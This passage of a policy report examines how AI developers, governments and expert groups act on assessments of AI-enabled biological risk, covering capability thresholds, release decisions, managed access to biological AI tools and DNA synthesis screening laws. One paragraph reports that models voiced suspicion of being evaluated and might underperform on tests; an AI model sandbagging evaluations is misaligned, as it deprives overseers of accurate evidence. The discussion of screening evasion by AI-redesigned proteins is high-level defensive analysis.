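Despite these criticisms, giving a number is better than giving none. A company that releases a model without extra safeguards has acted as if the added risk were small enough to accept, and nobody can find the mistake in its estimate if it never writes one down. Righetti's estimate can be corrected because anyone can examine it and put different figures into an online version of his model. A careful reader will notice that his summary tables label operational success as the share of people who would be stopped, although he uses it as the share who would succeed.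 Readers can also see that nearly half of the increase he estimates depends on more people wanting to attack, and reject that assumption without rejecting the rest.

These estimates are more useful for comparing choices than for stating the level of risk. The true yearly chance could easily be ten times higher or lower than 0.15%, so treating a model as safe at 0.9% and dangerous at 1.1% would be foolish. An expert group can be more confident that safeguards are worth more when AI helps many people than when it helps a few, and that a laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than another written test. If the group publishes a range, the assumptions behind it and the result that would change its mind, it can revise the estimate once the trial's results are available.

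## How developers act on the findings

AI companies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they have promised to take more precautions, and judge whether each new model has reached one. They rarely make release decisions by comparing an estimate of risk with a limit. Testers can make progress on whether a model has reached a threshold without knowing how many people want to cause an epidemic, but the threshold doesn't specify how much risk the company is willing to accept.

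### The current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. It defines them by who a model could help and what it could help those people do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025, uses the levels High and Critical.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What the company does |
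|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential | Maintains its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming and security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as Covid-19 | Applies protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advises policymakers on the most worrying threats |
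| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help to people with a basic technical background who want to create a known threat | Puts safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | Puts safeguards in place during development too |

The two companies set similar risk thresholds. Teran describes the tiers they chose in April 2026 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview as equivalent. Both models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but neither could help as much as an expert could with a new catastrophic weapon.

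For CB-2, Anthropic compares what a team could do with the model to what the same team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. This is sensible because if the company compared each model with the previous one, it might miss a large gain in capability that built up in small steps over many releases.

If it crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to do less than it recommends for the industry as a whole. It recommends that any developer at that level make a strong case that attackers won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security near the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, and its plan includes only the measures in the table.

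### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of planning how to acquire a weapon, expert red-teaming, virology tasks, knowledge questions and computational biology. After these evaluations, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that ASL-3 protections are meant to prevent.

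Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a release in two situations. The model could be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, in which case the weaker ASL-2 protections were enough. Or it could have passed the threshold, provided that the company had put ASL-3 protections in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Opus 4 didn't clearly fit either description, so Anthropic treated it as if it had passed the threshold, as a precaution.

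This was a good decision. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had introduced the ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost, but that this might not be possible for the protections at higher levels. Companies will find it harder to act under uncertainty when doing so means delaying a product for a year.

Anthropic had also just made its ASL-3 security standard slightly easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but the timing shows how much freedom a company has when it writes its own standard.

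### The Mythos 5 models and the disputed threshold

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the question became whether they also reached CB-2. In June the company decided that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

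Two weeks earlier, on 26 May, the company had changed the definition of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, describes the old wording as covering assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To reach CB-2 under the new wording, a model has to be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the old threshold, since significant help for well-resourced attackers seems close to what the old wording described.

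ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, but the company wrote in its own version history that the change "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely. A reasonable argument for the new wording is that almost any good model gives a team of experts some help, so a threshold based on help alone may not distinguish a dangerous model from a useful one. But a company that redefines a threshold just before a close decision should publish its verdict under both definitions.

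For some models, Anthropic has relied on comparisons with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and kept the ASL-3 protections. Relying on comparisons saves a lot of work, but if the close judgment on Mythos 5 was wrong, the decision on Opus 5 may be wrong too.

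The next model, Mythos 5.1, needed its own assessment. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, found that Anthropic's case depended mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model had not shown strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since a sequence-design task in May.

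Relying on human judgement makes sense for CB-2 because the threshold is about replacing a specialist's judgement, which a multiple-choice test can't measure. But good red-teamers are scarce, and two panels may disagree about what counts as an expert-level idea. Without a score, it is hard to tell how close a model came to the threshold or how much closer the next model is.

Help Net Security reports that UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its November release, but doesn't say whether any of them tested biology. It also reports that the new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It could also weaken conclusions based on a model's failure at a task, because a model that suspects it is being tested might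 underperform. There is no public evidence that models underperformed for this reason in the biology tests.

### Adjusting the safeguards afterwards

A company also has to decide how strict its safeguards should be, and Anthropic has loosened its biology filters twice since the summer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Early tests of Fable 5.2 then showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. When the filters block a biology request, Opus 5 answers it instead.

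Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's. If the August change didn't weaken safeguards either, most of the requests that Fable 5 had been blocking came from people doing ordinary biology. The filters would then have been hindering a lot of legitimate research, which would be a good reason to loosen them. However, outsiders can count the blocks that disappeared more easily than they can check whether the remaining ones stop the right people.

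### The missing risk tolerance

Several experts told Teran for the Spring 2026 scan that the field had focused on producing evaluation results without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. They argued that nobody can turn the results into policy without a stated *risk tolerance* or clear red lines. They wanted the field to stop using evaluations as its main governance tool.

Capability thresholds only partly answer this complaint. The phrase "significantly help" leaves the amount of help undefined, and neither company's threshold states how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. Anthropic described the catastrophic biological risk from Mythos Preview, with its safeguards, as "very low but not negligible". That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the company would have released a model with twice the risk.

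Suppose two AI companies, North and South, are each about to release the same cheese assistant. Fifty beginners a year try to copy the dairy's cheese. A trial finds that 2% of beginners succeed with only the internet, 6% with the assistant, and 3% with the assistant and its safeguards. North will accept one extra copy a year, and South will accept three. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Copies a year | Extra copies | North (limit 1) | South (limit 3) |
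|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 1 | – | – | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 | 2 | Do not release | Release |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.5 | 0.5 | Release | Release, but the safeguards are optional |

The companies agree about the evidence but make opposite decisions about whether to release the assistant without safeguards. As with Chloe's threshold, a bigger trial wouldn't settle which of them is right.

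A tolerance should also state how sure the company has to be that the risk is within it. If the trial was small, the true number of extra copies without safeguards might be anything from zero to five. South would release the assistant without safeguards if it went by the best estimate of two, but it would have to add them if it needed to rule out more than three. Anthropic effectively used the stricter kind of rule for Opus 4.

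The experts' complaint is somewhat overstated, since Anthropic acted on the Opus 4 results without having set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. But outsiders had no way to predict what it would do. Companies would still need judgement to apply a numerical limit, because estimates of risk are so rough, but they would have to explain why they thought a model fell within it.

### The developers' case for flexible thresholds

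The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The third version, from February 2026, replaced much of this with published goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the industry.

One of Anthropic's two main reasons is that fixed thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. The company supported the laboratory trial of 153 novices to get better evidence. The results were also ambiguous, and by the time they arrived there were more powerful models.

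Its other reason is that if one careful company pauses while the rest continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one can do less safety research. Under the current policy, Anthropic may therefore partly justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report if this argument is a major part of the justification.

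The argument from ambiguity supports flexibility about which tests a company uses, but not about how much risk it accepts. A company that had committed in 2023 to a particular quiz score would now be bound by a test that nobody thinks measures the danger. It could instead let its experts choose the best evidence each year and still commit in advance to a limit on the risk.

The argument from competition is more troubling, because every company can make it at once. If each of five developers excuses its model by pointing to the other four, all five will release models that none would have released alone. Requiring the board's approval makes the argument harder to use casually, but the board is part of the same company.

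### Companies as judges of their own models

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then send it to the board and the trust. An outside review of the risk report is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and has a public version that leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. A model could therefore reach CB-2 without triggering a compulsory review.

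Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They may publish their disagreements but can't overturn a decision. A separate yearly audit covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

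Outside evaluators have had more influence on the evidence developers use than on the conclusions they draw. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. That was enough time to run its question sets and some tasks for AI agents. Testing without the filters gave a clearer view of what the model could do, but it couldn't show how well the filters would work in public use. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also lists biological red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

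Some organisations that might check AI developers also take money from them. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. This funding doesn't necessarily make the lab's work wrong, and few others could pay for it, but the lab will need strong protection if it ever has to publish something its largest funders dislike.

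A company can also reach the right decision through a poor process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

### Managed access to biological AI tools

Most makers of biological AI tools have no responsible scaling officer. They are often academics who publish a tool with their paper and move on to the next project. Their safety decisions are mostly about who may use the tool and in what form.

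NTI's main proposal is managed access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which is based on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, sorts tools into four risk levels. It also distinguishes between giving someone the full model and letting them use it through an API, a connection to a copy that stays on the host's computers.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
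|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus and is unlikely to work for others | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

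Using an API lowers the requirements by one level, because the host can watch for unusual requests and keep the safeguards in place. An API can also help people who lack a powerful computer or programming skills.

The checks become stricter at each level. The host might first ask for an institutional email address, then for identification and evidence of scientific work, and finally look at grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project. Carter and Butchello admit that such checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One person they interviewed wanted a human rather than an automated system to make these decisions.

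*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes relying on research institutions, which already vet their staff through hiring, training and ethics review. It argues that most biological designs are useless without laboratory work, which requires an institution or a formal collaboration. This would be cheaper than asking every developer to investigate users it doesn't know. But in Righetti's model, about three-quarters of the attacks expected without AI come from people with doctorates in laboratory biology, many of whom would pass an affiliation check. Monitoring how these people use the tool may be more valuable than checking who they are.

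### The objections from open science

Rivera concluded in September 2025 that managed access was not the right control for current biological tools. Most academic groups can't afford the servers or the staff to maintain an API, and they have no special expertise in vetting users. Researchers often want to retrain a tool on their own data or build it into another program, which usually requires the weights and code.

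Secrecy also makes a tool harder to check. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code, a group of researchers complained that even the peer reviewers had not been able to see the code. Users of the public version could submit only ten jobs a day. The critics also warned that other scientists would waste time rebuilding the tool, as they had already done with AlphaFold 2.

Carter and Butchello answer some of this. They point out that some APIs let users retrain a model without seeing its weights, and they want hosts to accept peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for access. They also ask funders to offer free or cheap hosting. Rivera wants the US Department of Energy's laboratories to do something similar for future high-risk tools, so the two sides agree on more than they first appear to.

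Their main disagreement is over tools with a modest potential for misuse. NTI's framework would stop developers from openly releasing anything above level 1, including broad models that nobody has validated in a laboratory. Rivera thinks such restrictions would probably do more harm than good until somebody has described the threat properly. His argument is stronger for level 2, where restrictions would bring little benefit and many academics would have to change how they work, but NTI's is stronger for level 4, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Yassif, writing for NTI, says its next steps are to define the risk tiers clearly and help develop a platform to demonstrate managed access.

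### Leaving data out of training

Developers can also keep a tool from learning about dangerous organisms. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that leaving data on viruses and toxins out of training might prevent harmful designs. This approach appeals to academics because it costs little and seems to let them release everything else.

The developers of two well-known biological AI tools have left potentially dangerous data out of training. Evo's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, the public version of a protein model, removed potentially worrying proteins, including those found only in viruses. According to Rivera, neither tool lost much general ability, and ESM3-open became considerably worse at predicting viral fitness, presumably as intended.

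Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the kind of data its developers left out. Rivera reports that this happened to Evo, with viral data, shortly after its release. He therefore thinks data exclusion works only if the developer also controls access to the finished model, which makes exclusion much less appealing to people who want to publish openly.

Missing data can also hurt useful research. Vaccine developers need to know how changes to a virus affect the disease, and a tool trained without virus data won't help them much. Restricting data also favours wealthy laboratories, which can produce their own. For the few datasets that are really dangerous, Rivera prefers tiered access like that of All of Us, a US health research programme. Its users complete training and agree to a code of conduct, and their institutions accept responsibility for what they do. Users apply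 once, then describe each new project without needing fresh permission.

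## How governments and treaty bodies use the assessments

Almost everything described so far depends on a developer agreeing to it, whereas governments can compel people to act. Expert groups send governments a lot of advice, but it is usually hard to show that the advice changed a decision. An official may have ignored a report, or reached the same view without reading it. The most convincing evidence is an official text that cites the experts' work or uses their wording, or a repair made soon after experts found a flaw.

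### Government testing bodies

The best-known government testers are UK AISI and CAISI, the American centre for AI standards. Neither began with legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. They have relied on agreements with developers, who decide how much access to give.

In September 2025 OpenAI said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had improved the safeguards in response. The reports influenced a product rather than a law. A company is also more likely to announce the advice it took than the advice it rejected.

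There is better evidence that CAISI received advice than that the advice influenced it. It received both the Johns Hopkins submission and the National Academies' "if-then" recommendation when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025, but biosecurity remained part of its work.

Some influence probably comes from people who move between government and expert groups. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, led strategic partnerships at CAISI under both Biden and Trump and worked on biodefence policy in the White House, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She then went to RAND, where she led a large study of protections against AI-enabled biological weapons. She also signed the AIxBio Global Forum's statement. Outsiders will find little written evidence of advice that passes between a few people who have worked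 on both sides.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to meet those duties. The code lists four risks that every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess. One of them covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and its definition includes both lower barriers to entry and a larger potential impact, which is close to Sandbrink's distinction.

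Under the code, developers are expected to provide evidence from suitable methods, such as question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies, and evaluators are expected to make a serious effort to get a model's best performance. Developers normally also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Developers then report to the Commission's AI Office.

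Independent experts clearly influenced the text, since they led the drafting. The code's effect on biological risk is less certain because each company writes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. North and South, the two invented companies in the previous section, could both sign the code and still make opposite decisions about the same cheese assistant. The code also does not cover most biological AI tools, because they are not general-purpose models.

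### DNA screening becomes a condition of funding

Expert advice has probably had the most effect on the rules for buying synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Biosecurity experts value these checks because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it.

Nucleic acid screening began in industry. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers used it voluntarily. Epstein and colleagues describe the later American policies as a series of reactions by government and industry to events.

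In April 2024 the Biden White House told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. A year later President Trump ordered a replacement. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The new policy is much stricter. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test the screeners and suppliers by acting as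 an adversary, so the government no longer has to rely on suppliers' own assurances.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against the whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

Experts' reactions were favourable but qualified. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, cites several from a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but that some of its key terms remained vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only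 to new synthesisers, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

It is unclear which experts shaped the policy. In June 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium sent the White House a comment, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), which stressed the need to update screening standards regularly. The policy is consistent with this, since it calls for a review at least every four years. But almost anyone who had thought about the subject would have suggested updates, so the similarity is weak evidence that the comment influenced the policy.

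### The Senate bill

The policy's main gap is that it applies only to people who take federal money, so private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill that would cover these buyers, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741). They introduced it on 29 January, and Cotton's office announced it on 4 February.

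| | White House policy | S.3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States |
| What suppliers check | Orders of 50 or more nucleotides, and customers | Orders, against a federal list of sequences of concern, and customers |
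| Who checks the suppliers | NIST | Auditors under a system that the Commerce Department sets up, with adversarial tests at random intervals |
| Penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
| Status | Phased in, with full force in October 2027 | Not enacted |

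The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to write the detailed rules. The bill would let suppliers process orders faster for institutions with a good record and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. These exceptions matter because most people who order DNA are doing ordinary research, and a rule that delayed all of them would soon lose their support.

The bill's text is some evidence of expert influence. It cites earlier studies by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology as having found gaps in the government's oversight. Congress created that commission and has followed up on its work, whereas informal expert groups rarely have anyone to do this for them. In September 2026 the Republican chairs of a House committee and one of its subcommittees asked two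 science agencies and the Energy Department whether they had carried out the commission's recommendations, according to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026).

The bill has influential supporters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it in February. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and American DNA manufacturers in an open letter that called for mandatory screening, as described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). (FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter.)

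The AI executives' support deserves somewhat less weight than the DNA suppliers'. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that screening costs AI developers little because the suppliers do most of the work. However, suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want their competitors to bear the same costs.

A related House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills. Broad agreement has not been enough so far. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles, along with the risk that the industry will gain too much control over its own regulation. Hopkins is more hopeful about the effect abroad, because foreign suppliers may adopt American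 standards to keep selling to American customers.

### Whether screening can catch new designs

The main technical objection to such laws is that a list contains only known threats. A protein designed with AI could in principle have the same effect as a known toxin without closely resembling its sequence. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the American think tank CSIS, argues that static lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms. It says this ability was well beyond the most advanced AI systems at the time, but might be closer than it seemed.

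Experimental evidence supports part of the objection. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* that tested screening software entirely on computers. Some protein sequences that the researchers had redesigned with AI got past the software. The researchers did not show that these proteins would be dangerous, or even that they would work. Still, screening companies wrote and distributed fixes for the gap before the paper appeared.

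This is one of the clearest cases of expert influence in this field, and it didn't require a law. The researchers had found a specific flaw, and the companies that could fix it were easy to identify. Acting as quickly on a finding that AI "may lower barriers" would be much harder.

S.3741 includes two measures meant to deal with new designs. Officials could provisionally add sequences to the list through a fast procedure. NIST would also write guidelines for deciding whether a new sequence is of concern and build prototype models that predict what a sequence does. In principle, these measures address the objection reasonably well.

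The shortage of data that limits the design of pathogens also limits screening sequences by function. A model that could reliably predict whether an unfamiliar sequence was dangerous would itself be a concern, because someone could use it to search for dangerous designs. NIST would therefore have to restrict access to its best screening model, or at least to the parts that explain a result.

Supporters of screening are fairly open about this uncertainty. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. But Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, concede that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further repairs. They say they would give screening a lower priority if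 it stopped working well enough. To their credit, they wrote this the day after the release of the White House policy they had campaigned for.

### Rules for risky research

In July 2026 the White House also replaced its rules for dangerous biological research with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the policy prohibits seven categories of experiment. He adds that most of them appeared in the Fink report, which a National Academies committee published in 2004. If he is right, an expert list has influenced policy after 22 years. That is encouraging for people who write such lists, but a similar delay would be too long for lists meant to influence the next generation of AI models.

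The policy mostly doesn't restrict purely computational research, but it applies if that research leads someone to make an agent that meets the definition of dangerous research. It also has stricter rules for work with certain foreign organisations. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. This seems very similar to a horizon scan, and the group would be an obvious recipient for NTI's scan.

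The Johns Hopkins list of capabilities still uses categories from the previous administration's 2024 policy. Johns Hopkins must now either revise the list to match the new categories or keep one that no longer matches American policy.

### From a workshop to a ranked list

RAND has run a series of workshops and studies to help officials who accept that there is a risk decide what to do first. It held one workshop with NTI in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 25 experts took part and recommended replacing broad scenarios with specific, measurable indicators, each tied to an action. The National Academies proposed much the same a month later. The workshop may have influenced that proposal, or the same idea may have been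 circulating among the same people.

RAND held the next workshop in January 2026 with an organisation called Helena. Small teams drawn from the 22 participants each worked on one part of the chain between an AI model and an attack, such as the model's capabilities or the supply of materials. They proposed measures, then listed what each would depend on, how it might fail and what trade-offs it would involve. RAND published the results as a set of options, with draft plans and the people responsible for each. The policy experts who met in May, described earlier, developed these draft plans further.

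In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) collected measures from many sources, mainly existing proposals, and arranged them by the step of an attack each would interrupt. In their September 2025 working paper, they chose seven to develop first.

The dairy can show why feasibility belongs in such a ranking. Suppose 100 rivals want to copy its cheese, and it is considering three measures. (The figures are invented.)

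| Measure | Rivals stopped if it happens | Chance that it happens | Expected number stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid AI models to discuss cheese | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Check who buys whole wheels | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Inspect markets for copies | 30 | 50% | 15 |

The ban would stop the most rivals, but it comes last because hardly anyone would agree to it. The dairy should start by checking its customers.

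Adding up the separate effects of two measures can overstate what they achieve together. If checks alone would stop 20 of every 100 rivals and inspections alone would stop 30, the two together would stop 44, not 50, provided they work independently. If the inspections would catch everyone the checks catch, the total is only 30. A ranking that scores each measure separately doesn't account for this overlap.

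Guerra led RAND's largest study, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August 2026. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), its nine strategies have four broad aims: to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. Preparing hospitals and vaccines counts partly as deterrence, since an attack likely to fail is less attractive. Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not been crossed, and called for layers of protection that reinforce one another. Based on the dairy calculation, it seems better to choose layers that fail for different reasons.

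The White House's DNA policy fits the aim of disrupting access to materials, but RAND's study can't have prompted it, because President Trump had ordered the policy 15 months before the study appeared. The study's influence will be easier to judge if agencies adopt some of its less familiar proposals.

### Advice to the world

The international signatories of the AIxBio Global Forum's 2025 statement jointly warned that AI could weaken existing defences, including disease surveillance, medical treatments and DNA screening. States might then find biological weapons more useful. The signatories thought AI-designed pathogens worse than natural ones could be feasible within a few years if nobody developed adequate safeguards.

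The statement's signatories include scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, an employee of Anthropic and a former prime minister of New Zealand. Their agreement makes it harder for any one government to dismiss the danger as a rival's propaganda. They called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together, but set no deadline and assigned no specific tasks, so it would be hard to say what following their advice would involve. NTI published recommended actions separately.

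The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more closely connected to governments, because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. One of its main biological findings is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This gives officials a common starting point, but the finding relies largely on the companies' own judgements, and repeating those judgements in an international report does not make them independent evidence.

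The Biological Weapons Convention could provide a more permanent route for assessments to reach governments, though RAND notes that the treaty predates current AI and is poorly suited to the problems AI raises. A scientific advisory body, like the one the InterAcademy Partnership rehearsed in Trieste, could at least keep the treaty's members informed. In December 2024, negotiators failed to agree on creating one. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that nearly all the others support.

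DNA screening may be a more promising subject for talks between the United States and China. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, so American rules alone would leave many suppliers uncovered. It argues that both governments could require screening without giving up much or trusting each other's promises about AI models. That seems plausible, although checking whether a foreign supplier screens its orders would still require some access to it.

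### Where advice gets lost

Governments can ignore advice more easily when nobody has to respond to it. A government could require a named office to reply to each horizon scan within, say, three months, saying which findings it accepts and why. OSTP's new group on biology and AI could do this. The reply could be published without anything sensitive, which would give outsiders some evidence, now lacking, of whether the scans made a difference.

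Secrecy is harder to fix, because a public list of DNA suppliers that failed NIST's tests would help criminals choose where to order. Monrad and colleagues therefore want disclosures by governments and suppliers to leave enough uncertainty that nobody can easily identify the weak suppliers. But if NIST publishes nothing, Congress can't tell whether the system works. S.3741 would require a yearly report of how many suppliers had been verified, which would be of little use to an attacker. Adding the share that passed the adversarial tests would make the report more useful.

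Policy is also much slower than model development. President Trump ordered the new DNA policy in May 2025, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The White House issued it 18 months later, when Anthropic was about to release Mythos 5.2, and it won't take full effect for another 11 months. A rule can keep up if it leaves the technical details to a body that can revise them quickly. The new policy does this by putting NIST in charge of the standards, but NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". CSIS sensibly puts funding for NIST first among its recommendations.

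A change of government can undo advice that officials have already accepted. After the May 2025 order, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, stated only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Suppliers were still waiting for guidance in October 2026. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) warned that a federal standard was due to switch from judging DNA sequences by resemblance to judging them by function on 13 October, and that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The White House announced its new policy about three weeks later.

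A later president could revise this policy too. A law would be harder to reverse, but S.3741 and H.R. 10197 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress, where the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills.
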